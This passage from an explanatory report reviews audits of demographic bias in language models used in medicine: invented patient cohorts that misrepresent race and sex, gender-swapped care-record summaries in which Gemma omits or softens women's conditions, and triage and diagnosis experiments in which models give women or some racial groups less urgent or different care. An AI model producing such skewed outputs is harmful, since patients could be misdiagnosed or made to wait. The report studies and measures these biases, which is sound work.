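*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, which tested models on clinicians' vignettes, reports a similar pattern in psychiatry.

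This 2026 paper notes that depression and generalized anxiety are typically 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, yet the models assigned a female sex almost every time. It argues that prevalence cannot account for such uniform answers. That is true of prevalence alone, but a tendency to choose the more common sex can explain them. Women make up 60% to 67% of patients at those ratios, so a model that always chose a woman would score between +33 and +40.

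The results for race are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-R1's highest score for Black patients was +81. Since the share of Black patients a model generates cannot exceed 100%, their real share for that condition was at most 19%. With five racial categories, the largest must contain at least 20% of patients, so Black patients were not the largest group. In the synthetic records, the largest Yi model made 77% of its patients with high blood pressure Black, when the real share is about 15%. It therefore scored +62 for Black patients, whereas a model that always chose the most common patient would have scored −15.

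A likely explanation is that the models treat the group at highest risk as if it were the group with the most patients. If a group makes up 13% of the population and its members are twice as likely as other people to have a disease, they will account for 23% of patients (26 of every 113). The disease is "more prevalent in" this group, but more than three-quarters of patients come from outside it. A model that made every invented patient a member of the group would score +77, close to the highest scores that Docking and colleagues found.

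If models merely assume that the user wants a typical case, telling them otherwise should help. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) asked five other models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) for 100 cases of each of ten diseases, with instructions to assign race according to epidemiological distributions and to avoid stereotypes. For every disease, the racial mix of each model's cases still differed significantly from the real one.

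The gaps were large. Xing and Gouliev measured them with the chi-square statistic, which is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. GPT-4.1 had the smallest average, 152, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest, 211. For comparison, a model that named the same group in all 100 cases would score 150 for a disease in which that group makes up 40% of patients.

A model that writes one case at a time can produce roughly the right mix of patients even though it cannot check its running totals. It chooses words at random according to their probabilities, so it could give groups A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. Xing and Gouliev used a setting that makes likely words somewhat more likely, but if race depended on a single word, this would raise group A only from 45% to about 50%. The models therefore fail because they give the groups the wrong probabilities, even when instructed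 to match real patients.

### The figures used for comparison

A misrepresentation score is only as accurate as the real share that researchers subtract. Docking and colleagues took their real shares from the set that Zack and colleagues compiled for the original audit, as did Xing and Gouliev, so an error in that set would affect all three audits. The mix of patients can also change within a few years, especially for an infection such as COVID-19. An error of five or ten points would hardly alter a score of +75, but it could move a condition near the 20-point line to the other side.

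The categories are American and coarse. Docking and colleagues point out that they treat "Hispanic" as a race, although it is usually considered an ethnicity, and leave out Native American, multiracial, nonbinary and transgender patients. The audits therefore cannot show how models represent people in the omitted groups.

Evidence from elsewhere is sparse. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* asked two older OpenAI models for 250 patients each in the United Kingdom, without naming a disease. Neither invented anyone younger than 25 or older than 56. Men made up 65% of one group and 93% of the other, although women are a slight majority of the population. One model used only nine full names for all its patients, which suggests that it was repeating a few stock characters. The researchers inferred sex and ethnicity from names, so that model's results depended largely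 on how they classified those nine. They also compared the invented patients with the census, although people who need a doctor are older on average than the general population.

### Simulated patients for students to interview

Some medical schools use language models to play patients so that students can practise asking questions. Yesil (2026), in *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes*, describes a preprint audit of one such simulation, a consultation about drugs that prevent HIV infection. The researchers set each patient's identity, using 216 combinations of six demographic characteristics, and examined the behaviour that the model added across 4,320 conversations.

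Anal sex appeared in the cases of all the gay men, 83% of the bisexual men and 3% of the heterosexual men. Sexual behaviour differs between these groups, so a difference alone is not an error. But if every gay man's case includes anal sex, a student could learn to ask about a man's orientation and skip the questions about his sexual behaviour. A heterosexual man who needs the drugs might then never hear about them. A patient's education also strongly predicted the social and economic position that the model assigned, but this is weaker evidence of bias because the two are closely linked in real life.

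The model's biases could also cancel out. It first wrote a script for each patient and then improvised the conversation. It gave women higher alcohol use in the scripts but played them as drinking less in conversation, so the difference disappeared from the combined result. An audit of only the finished conversations would have found no bias in alcohol use, even though students would have met patients whose answers did not match their case histories.

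### What the errors mean for each use

The typical-patient objection is a weak defence of synthetic data, because synthetic records are supposed to represent a population. A diagnostic tool trained on the Yi model's records of high blood pressure would be trained on a population that was about three-quarters Black. The effect on the tool would be the same whether the cause was false knowledge or a habit of writing the same sort of case.

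Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing each patient's race, gender and age at random from real statistics and asking the model to write only the rest. They need statistics for combinations of these traits, because a data set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Hispanic patients but almost no Hispanic women. The simulated consultations show that specifying a patient's identity does not stop a model from adding stereotyped behaviour.

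The objection is stronger for teaching. A lecturer often wants a single typical case, and a misrepresentation score is no reason to avoid one. The harm comes from a set of cases in which the same sort of patient always has the same disease, and lecturers can avoid that by assigning the patients' identities themselves.

In *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies and found that only four explicitly evaluated bias. Most of the 72 relied on small panels of experts to judge the material. An expert can spot a wrong drug dose in one case, but a skewed mix of patients becomes visible only across hundreds of cases. In one of the four studies, having the model write its own prompts changed the racial mix but did not make it match that of real patients. Another of the 72 suggested that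 asking explicitly for inclusive content may produce more varied cases. More variety would help a lecturer, but it would not make a synthetic data set accurate.

Template notes carry a different risk, that invented details will stay in the chart. A doctor might ask a model for a standard sarcoidosis note and fill in the details later. If the template begins "45-year-old African American woman" and the doctor overlooks a word that doesn't fit the patient, the chart will be wrong. An AI scribe usually has less room to invent, because the consultation supplies the patient's details, but it may still have to fill a gap when nobody mentions the patient's age or gender aloud. This could explain Gordon's drafts with the wrong gender or age, although a transcription error could too.

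These audits cannot show whether anyone was treated worse, because invented patients receive no care. Docking and colleagues call for research that tests directly whether the same biases affect clinical decisions. The newest models that Docking and colleagues and Xing and Gouliev tested date from 2025, so hospitals that use newer models would need to repeat the count. This requires no patient data and only a few thousand requests.

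## Experiments that change the patient's identity and compare the summaries

A hospital file already describes the patient, so a model summarising it doesn't have to invent one. To test whether the patient's gender or race affects the summary, researchers give the model two versions of the same file that differ only in that detail and compare the results.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the standard that these experiments apply. A model treats a person fairly if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

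P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Suppose A is gender and X is everything else in a woman's record. The left side is the probability that the model produces output y for her as she is, and the right side is the probability that it would produce y if she were a man. The definition requires these probabilities to be equal for every possible output. It uses probabilities because the record omits some relevant facts about her, and an auditor can only estimate them from what the record contains.

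A language model can process two versions of a record that differ only in the patient's identity, whereas nobody can observe how a doctor would have treated the same woman had she been a man. If the model's outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the change of identity caused the difference. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that the comparison still can't show why the model responded to the change.

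Swapping words in a record is a narrower test than the definition of counterfactual fairness requires. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without using race in its pricing. A driver of another race might have had a car of another colour, so the definition requires changing the colour as well as the race. An auditor who only changes "Mrs" to "Mr" in a care record leaves other details that might have been different for a man, such as who looks after him at home. A model could pass this swap test and still treat men and women unfairly because of those details.

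Free text is also much harder to compare than a price or a score. When a model assigns an urgency level, auditors can count how often it changes, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites rates of 9.9% to 43.8% for gender swaps in emergency triage. But a model that summarises the same record twice will usually choose different words, so nearly every pair of summaries differs. Two summaries can mean the same thing with few words in common, and a single different word can change the patient's care. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) notes that some differences are only grammatical, since English needs "he" in one version and "she" in the other.

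Researchers have to decide which features of the summaries to compare. *Bias in News Summarization* used the term inclusion bias for differences in which groups of people a news summary mentions. For care records, inclusion bias concerns which facts about the patient a summary mentions, and researchers can look for it by counting terms related to a topic. They can look for linguistic bias by counting individual words.

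### 617 care records in two versions

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. It uses real records from a London local authority, specifically the "pen portraits" in which social workers describe an older person's needs. The study used portraits of 200 to 500 words and left out any that would describe a different situation if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a history of mastectomy or domestic violence.

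Meta's Llama 3 corrected spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each description with the opposite gender. For example, "Mrs Smith", who could not move about her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith", who could not move about his. Rickman then used software to check that both versions had the same number of sentences and, not counting gendered words such as "man" and "woman", the same number of words in each sentence. Removing the mismatched pairs left 617. Of the originals in these pairs, 361 described women and 256 described men, with an average age of 82.5.

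Four models summarised both versions. Rickman included Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, as benchmarks. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, and Rickman used small versions with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model summarised each version at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

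To compare the pairs, Rickman used sentiment software to score how positive or negative each summary was. Rickman also counted terms on four themes, such as physical health, to look for inclusion bias, and counted individual words to look for linguistic bias. The male and female inputs contained each theme's terms equally often, so any consistent gap between the male and female summaries had to come from the model that wrote them.

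Testing thousands of words will turn up a few differences by chance, so Rickman counted a difference only if it passed two statistical tests, one of them adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Model | Words used significantly more for one gender | Themes with a significant difference | Physical health terms (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 21 | Subjective language, more for men | 6,735 / 6,734 |
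| T5 | 2 | None | 5,568 / 5,640 |
| Gemma | 34 | Physical health, mental health and physical appearance, all more for men | 14,391 / 15,065 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | None | 13,696 / 13,618 |

Llama 3's summaries for men and women did not differ significantly in words, themes or sentiment. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often in sentences about how well they managed despite their impairments.

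Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 against 689), so it did not simply present men as incapable and women as capable. It was more direct about men in general, while it often began a woman's summary by describing the document, with a phrase such as "The text describes". The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, the largest gap for any word. In a summary with a length limit, such phrases leave less room for information about the patient, which may explain some of what the women's summaries lack.

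The older models also showed no single stereotype. BART used "emotional" more often for women (33 times, versus 6 for men) but "anxious" more often for men (30 times, versus once for women).

### One person, two summaries

One of Rickman's examples concerns an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma's summary of the male version described Mr Smith as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the female version, Mrs Smith, read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

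Both summaries could be accurate, but the woman's omits that she has no care package, which is inclusion bias, and describes her poor mobility as "limitations", which is linguistic bias. A care manager choosing between the two would probably visit Mr Smith first. In another pair, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's called them "health complications".

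Rickman chose such examples because they show the difference clearly, but the average gap was much smaller. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, using about 4.1 physical health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. "Unable" appeared 97 more times in the summaries for men, or about one extra use for every 38 pairs.

Even when the average difference between summaries is small, one person's summary can contain a serious error. BART described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times, a difference that is not statistically significant. In one pair, though, the woman's summary included a sentence about "unwise decisions about her care needs" that was missing from the man's. Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a care professional treats her.

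### Omission or invention

When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, either the model invented it for the man or it left it out for the woman. Rickman checked all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms, which gave 1,599,264 chances for a model to name a condition that was not in the record. The models did so 18 times, 11 for women and 7 for men.

The four models invented a condition 18 times in 29,616 summaries, or about once in every 1,600. The figure of 1.6 million opportunities makes invention look rarer than it was, because most of those opportunities were for conditions that no sensible summary of the record would have mentioned. The seven conditions invented for men across all four models cannot explain why Gemma alone used 674 more physical health terms for men than for women. Gemma must mostly have left out women's conditions or replaced them with vaguer words.

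The check covered only named conditions, so it would have missed a summary that described a patient as "independent" without support from the record, or one that misstated how serious an illness was.

Omissions also seem to be the more common fault in summaries that doctors use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool built into their EHR. They reported missing information more often than invented information, although one summary had changed a patient's heart valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". The study did not compare groups of patients, but the finding matters here because a doctor has no reason to check the chart for a diagnosis missing from the summary, as they might for one that looks suspicious.

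*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, an earlier study, did find invented details. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write medical reports on the same patients with different races. In 16 of 200 reports, the model showed bias in how it restated the patient's information. For example, it invented a safari trip in South Africa for Black male patients. The task may partly explain why these results differ from Rickman's, because the model also had to supply a diagnosis, a treatment and a likely outcome, which left it more room to add things. GPT-3.5-turbo is also long out of date.

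### What sentiment scores measure

Both sentiment tools in Rickman's main analysis scored Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. The word counts and paired examples suggest that Gemma was biased against women, but an auditor with only the sentiment scores might have concluded the opposite. Negative terms in a care record, such as "delirium" and "unable to wash", are reasons to give someone help, and a summary that omits them sounds more positive.

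The two tools' scores were also barely correlated, at 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. SiEBERT, trained on reviews and social media posts, labels each sentence positive or negative. Regard, designed to detect bias against demographic groups, gives a score between 0 and 1. As summaries got longer, Regard scored them as more positive and SiEBERT as more negative. For BART's summaries, the tools rated different genders as the more positively described.

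Rickman rejected another tool, based on a model called DistilBERT, because it was itself biased. Rickman ran all three tools on the original pairs of texts, which were identical except for gender, before any model summarised them. An appendix to a working-paper version, Rickman (2025), reports that the DistilBERT tool scored the male texts 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Regard measured a gap of the same size, in the same direction, between Gemma's summaries of women and men. An auditor using the DistilBERT tool could therefore have found a gap that large even if Gemma had treated women and men alike.

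The difference in Gemma's output was still real. In the working paper, Rickman redrew the sample of records 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. Gemma's gap was significant at the 1% level every time with SiEBERT, and at the 5% level 962 times with Regard. Llama 3's gap was significant at the 5% level in slightly under 5% of the samples, about as often as would be expected by chance. The scores were therefore good evidence that Gemma wrote differently about men and women, but they did not reliably show which group it put at a disadvantage.

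Language models can also misjudge the tone of medical text. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, a Mistral model labeled the sentiment of language in psychiatric notes, and researchers checked a sample by hand. The model identified 70% of the language they considered negative but only 43% of the language they considered positive.

The model chosen to judge the answers can also affect the result. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) used hundreds of simulated mental health patients and varied both the answering model and the judging model. As the paper's full title indicates, a significant result from one combination of models may not generalise to others.

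People can judge meaning better than a word count can. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, human graders read answers to pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity. They decided that the answers should have been the same for 91% of the pairs, yet most of the answers differed in content. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation, since a model can also give two different answers to the same question. To separate bias from chance, an auditor needs to know how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated.

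### How far Rickman's results reach

According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already current. That is a fair reason not to apply the result to Google's newer models, but only a new test could show whether they are free of the problem.

The same caution applies to the finding of no gender bias in Llama 3's summaries. It covers one small model, one type of record and the features that Rickman counted, so the study could have missed differences in emphasis or sentence order. Rickman also mentions research that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia material.

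Llama 3 wrote the gender-swapped records that it later summarised. Any advantage this gave it is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with Gemma, given the check on sentences and words. A second experiment on about 400 synthetic notes also found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

The records were shorter and tidier than most patient files. Rickman could not use longer ones, partly because confidentiality rules kept the data on a secure system with limited computing power. A patient file can contain decades of notes, so a summary has to leave out far more. A model then has more chances to choose different facts for different patients, but the experiment cannot show whether it would.

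### Discharge instructions and race

Hanna (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on race and found no bias. The data came from 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3) each wrote discharge instructions for every encounter four times, with only the patient's description changed between African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White.

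Hanna compared the instructions for tone, subjectivity, reading difficulty, the most frequent words and the number of named things, such as places and organisations. Only one comparison, of the named things in GPT-4's instructions, produced a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Seven measures across four models made 28 tests, so chance alone would produce one or two such results.

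The null result is weak evidence that the models were fair. Hanna acknowledges that 100 encounters may be too few to reveal subtle differences. The analysis also lost much of the benefit of using four versions of each encounter, because it treated them as if they described unrelated patients. Ordinary differences between encounters could therefore hide an effect of race.

If Rickman had compared 100 of Gemma's summaries of women with 100 of its summaries of men without pairing them, the standard error of the gap in SiEBERT sentiment scores would have been about 0.035. Gemma's gap was 0.042, so the unpaired test would usually have missed it.

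### Why the results differ

Hanna's experiment and the one with the invented safari both tested GPT-3.5-turbo but got opposite results. The researchers who found the safari compared what the reports said about each patient. Hanna measured general properties of the text, and an invented holiday would hardly affect its average tone or reading difficulty. Of Hanna's measures, "South Africa" would be likely to affect only the count of named things, and a few such cases could easily make no noticeable difference to the total.

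The word counts had a similar limitation, because Hanna compared only the 10 and 50 most frequent words in each model's instructions. In discharge instructions for patients with HIV, these probably include "medication" and "doctor". A word like "noncompliant" could appear in a few patients' instructions without being among them.

The models in Hanna's experiment also had little to leave out, because they received only a short table with the patient's demographic details, main diagnosis and HIV control. Rickman's models had to select details from several hundred words about a person's life. Hanna's table gave the patient's race once, whereas Rickman's gender-swapped descriptions indicated gender in almost every sentence, through words such as "she" and "her". This repetition may make gender more likely to affect a model's summary, although neither study tested this.

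Even studies that use similar measures can reach different results. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, compares Hanna's result with a study by Amin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports. The reading level of those simplified reports did vary with the race given in the request. Radiology reports are dense, so a model can simplify them to different degrees, while discharge instructions are supposed to be simple from the start.

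A reading score is also only a rough guide to whether a patient will understand the text. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), which examines how models explain diagnoses to different patients, warns against equating readability with understanding. Two sets of instructions can have the same score even if only one mentions a dangerous side effect.

Checking only a model's medical decisions can miss stereotypes, since a model may give the same diagnosis to two patients and still describe one of them in stereotyped terms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore added race and sex to clinical cases and tested separately whether the models' answers stayed the same and whether their explanations contained stereotypes.

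### Visit notes and patient messages

There is less evidence on AI scribes than on summaries. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether scribes increase, reduce or merely change the bias in human-written notes.

Changing only the patient's label, for example from "White" to "Hispanic" in an English transcript, would also miss some of the ways a scribe can fail particular patients. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* put interpreters' mistakes into simulated consultations in English and Spanish, and the scribes carried those mistakes into the notes. A Spanish-speaking patient could therefore get a less accurate note even if ethnicity had no effect on the scribe's output.

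Replies to patients' messages have attracted more research. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. The studies commonly measured the length of a draft and how much clinicians changed it before sending. These measures help a hospital decide whether the tool saves time, but they don't show whether two patients who ask the same question get equally useful replies.

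HealthDay (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues studied 3.6 million message threads from 511,020 patients to learn why care teams respond less often to patients from historically marginalized groups. They found that writing style could explain about half of the disparities. If a model also responds to style, an experiment that changes only the race in the patient's file will underestimate the difference between the replies that real patients receive. To detect the full difference, researchers would also have to vary how the message is written while keeping the medical question the same.

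## Experiments that change the patient's identity and compare the decisions

Decisions are easier to compare than summaries because two urgency levels or two painkillers either match or differ. Decisions are also more directly tied to allocational harm, since a patient assigned a less urgent level may wait longer for a doctor.

### From a record to a recommendation

An emergency department could use a model to help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Software would fill a template with details from the patient's record, such as age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medicines, and add a question with a fixed set of answers. In the United States, the answers are usually the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 for a patient who needs resuscitation to 5 for one who can wait.

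A language model processes a patient's sex and medical facts as part of the same text, so the word "female" can affect the probabilities of its answers just as a heart rate of 104 can. If levels 2 and 3 are almost equally likely, even a word with a small effect can change the recommendation.

To test for this, auditors give the model both versions of a counterfactual pair and calculate the flip rate:

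flip rate = pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs

Auditors also count the flips in each direction, because a flip rate does not show which patients are treated worse. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, divided the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level by the number that gave it to the man. A ratio of 1 means that the flips gave women and men the less urgent level equally often.

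Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, assigned different levels in 1,098 of 9,346 pairs, a flip rate of 11.7%. The ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man was 1.34, or about 629 to 469. The difference of about 160 pairs is a net tilt against women of 1.7 in every 100 pairs.

### GPT-4's diagnoses, tests and suspicions

The best-known early experiments come from the study in which GPT-4 made most of its sarcoidosis patients Black women. In *Coding Inequity*, the study's 2023 preprint, Zack, Lehman and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases in which race and gender should not have affected the diagnosis. They wrote versions of each case in which the patient was a man or a woman and was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. They ran each version 25 times, asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the next tests and treatments. In seven of the 19 cases (37%), the patient's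 identity significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

One case described a sexually active student with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put glandular fever first for all White patients, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men it put gonorrhoea first. In another case, the patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher for women than for men (an average position of 7.5 against 8.6). The sore throat result is more worrying, because GPT-4 still put the clot first in the second case and a doctor would probably treat a seventh and a ninth suggestion much the same.

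GPT-4 recommended a CT scan, MRI or abdominal ultrasound for about 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that this difference also appears in the published version. The researchers then reused a heart case from an earlier study of cardiologists. GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important 70.5% of the time when the patient was a man and 57.5% when the patient was a woman. The cardiologists' ratings of that test had not differed significantly by the patient's gender, although they had rated angiography as more useful for men.

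In the third experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge patients' honesty and behaviour in eight cases written by others to study bias in nurses. Its answers differed significantly by race or gender for 23% of the questions. Brigham and Women's Hospital, where some of the researchers work, reports that GPT-4 was more likely to rate Black men as abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, than Asian, Black, Hispanic or White women.

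Every comparison in that sentence is between Black men and women, so none of them shows that race made the difference. In the preprint, men in general scored 2.63 and women 2.24 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the patient is abusing Percocet) to 5 (strongly agree). GPT-4 also rated White patients as more likely than others to exaggerate their pain, the reverse of the usual racial stereotype. Zack and colleagues found no single group for which GPT-4 was consistently worse, so averaging over all 19 cases could have hidden differences within them. Their results also come from a model that is long out of date.

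### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

In the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version without an identity label and 23 versions with one, such as "unhoused", "bisexual" or "high-income". The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, where to treat the patient (at home, in a ward or in intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

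The version that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025 included 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and 1.7 million answers. It also compared the models' answers with physicians', according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. They also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, although TechTarget reports the multiple as relative to what was clinically indicated. These descriptions imply different baselines,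 so the multiple should be interpreted with caution.

In the preprint, the size of the effect varied greatly with the question. With all nine models combined, labels such as "Black", "unhoused" and "transgender woman" raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra "urgent" answers per 100. But GPT-4o's score for recommending a mental health assessment was 73% higher for unhoused patients than for the same patients without a label.

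The preprint by Omar and colleagues also uses "invasive" in an unusual sense. Its "invasiveness score" is the average of the answers on urgency, testing and place of treatment. None of the four questions covered surgery or any other treatment procedure, so recommending admission to a ward for observation counted as more invasive than recommending that the patient go home.

### Gender in emergency triage

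Young and Matthews built their 9,346 pairs from real vital signs, complaints and medicines in the records of a Boston emergency department. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names that matched each patient's recorded race and gender. They then changed both the name and the gender to make the second version in each pair. Five models assigned a triage level to every version.

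The last column of the table shows the flip rates from a "blind" test, in which the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced pronouns such as "she" with "they". The net tilt can be calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women ÷ flips against men | Net tilt against women, per 100 pairs | Flip rate in the blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
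| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate was above 5%, the threshold they had set in advance for random variation. But the blind test suggests that most flips by the three models with the highest flip rates may have had nothing to do with gender. Without names, ages or gendered words, the two versions of a pair should have been identical, so a flip would mean that the model had answered the same question differently. Nemotron flipped in 63.5% of these pairs, and DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often as when the versions differed. The researchers measured this random variation directly only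 for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers when they repeated a prompt.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random changes should go against women and men equally often. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 2.15 with the patient's identity in the text and 1.00 in the blind test. The imbalance was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. An emergency department that used either model could therefore make women with possible heart attacks wait longer than men with the same symptoms.

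Gemini's ratio also rose with patient age, from 0.91 for those under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. In human care, the best-known gap in deaths after a heart attack affects younger women, so an auditor who looked only for familiar human biases might have focused on younger patients and missed the larger disparity among older ones.

A further experiment separated the effect of the stated gender from that of the name. When the researchers changed only the gender words in the text given to DeepSeek, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", the ratio was 1.57. When they changed only the name, using another of the same race and gender, the ratio was 1.02. DeepSeek's output therefore depended mainly on the stated gender.

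For Gemini, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.00 and changing only the name gave 0.82. Young and Matthews infer that Gemini's tilt against women comes from the combination of name and gender. This inference is less certain because Gemini's flip rate was 19.2% when only the gender changed and 18.5% when only the name changed, compared with 11.7% when both changed. The researchers ran these extra tests through a different online service from the main experiment, which may have caused many of the flips.

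Two obvious remedies often backfired. Telling the models to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Telling them to reason step by step raised the flip rate of every model except Gemini, which then put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Some of this may be instability rather than bias, but instability would also be a problem in a hospital.

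DeepSeek was more likely to assign a less urgent level to a patient described as a woman than to the same patient described as a man. A common fairness check would have missed this difference because the levels were about equally informative for both sexes. At each level, the shares of women and men whom the hospital had actually admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Pain and opioids in 17 models

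The same two researchers published the newest audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, in November 2026. To avoid the weakness in their triage study, they measured how often each model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

The researchers first tested four small models on six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. They then tested 17 models on the same six cases, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They also tested 14 of these 17 models on 50 more cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, a public test set. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 24 configurations in all.

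Each case had versions in which the patient was a man or a woman of one of four races. Half of the tests stated the patient's identity outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and the other half implied it with a name. The model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a painkiller or, for the Q-Pain cases, decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a White man in the same case. Where the service allowed it, they also used the same random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices.

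In a pilot, two of the four models always copied the patient's own pain rating when the case included one, and the other two copied it 83% and 61% of the time. Copying the rating would hide any bias in how a model assesses pain, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

The second experiment produced 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient. After correction for the number of comparisons, none showed a statistically significant difference. A study that is too small can also produce this result, so the researchers tested whether they could rule out differences above a certain size. They could for pain ratings, where every difference was smaller than one point, about half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a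 quarter of a point.

When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. Among these, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room to treat him better than anyone else. The reference answer in all 50 cases is to give the drug, so the test set has no doubtful cases, where suspicion that a patient is seeking drugs would be more likely to matter.

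The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of answers, and Llama 3.2 in 93%. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model through another service at a higher numerical precision, it recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. A hospital that audits one version of a model therefore can't assume that the result still holds after the supplier changes the settings.

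The commercial models in the audit were small and cheap, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. All the models answered a single short prompt in a fixed format, without a patient file. They had to choose from a list, whereas a doctor might want to start with a weaker drug and check again in an hour. The models also wrote a one-sentence explanation for each answer, but the researchers did not analyse these, so a stereotype in them would have gone unnoticed.

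### Noise and names

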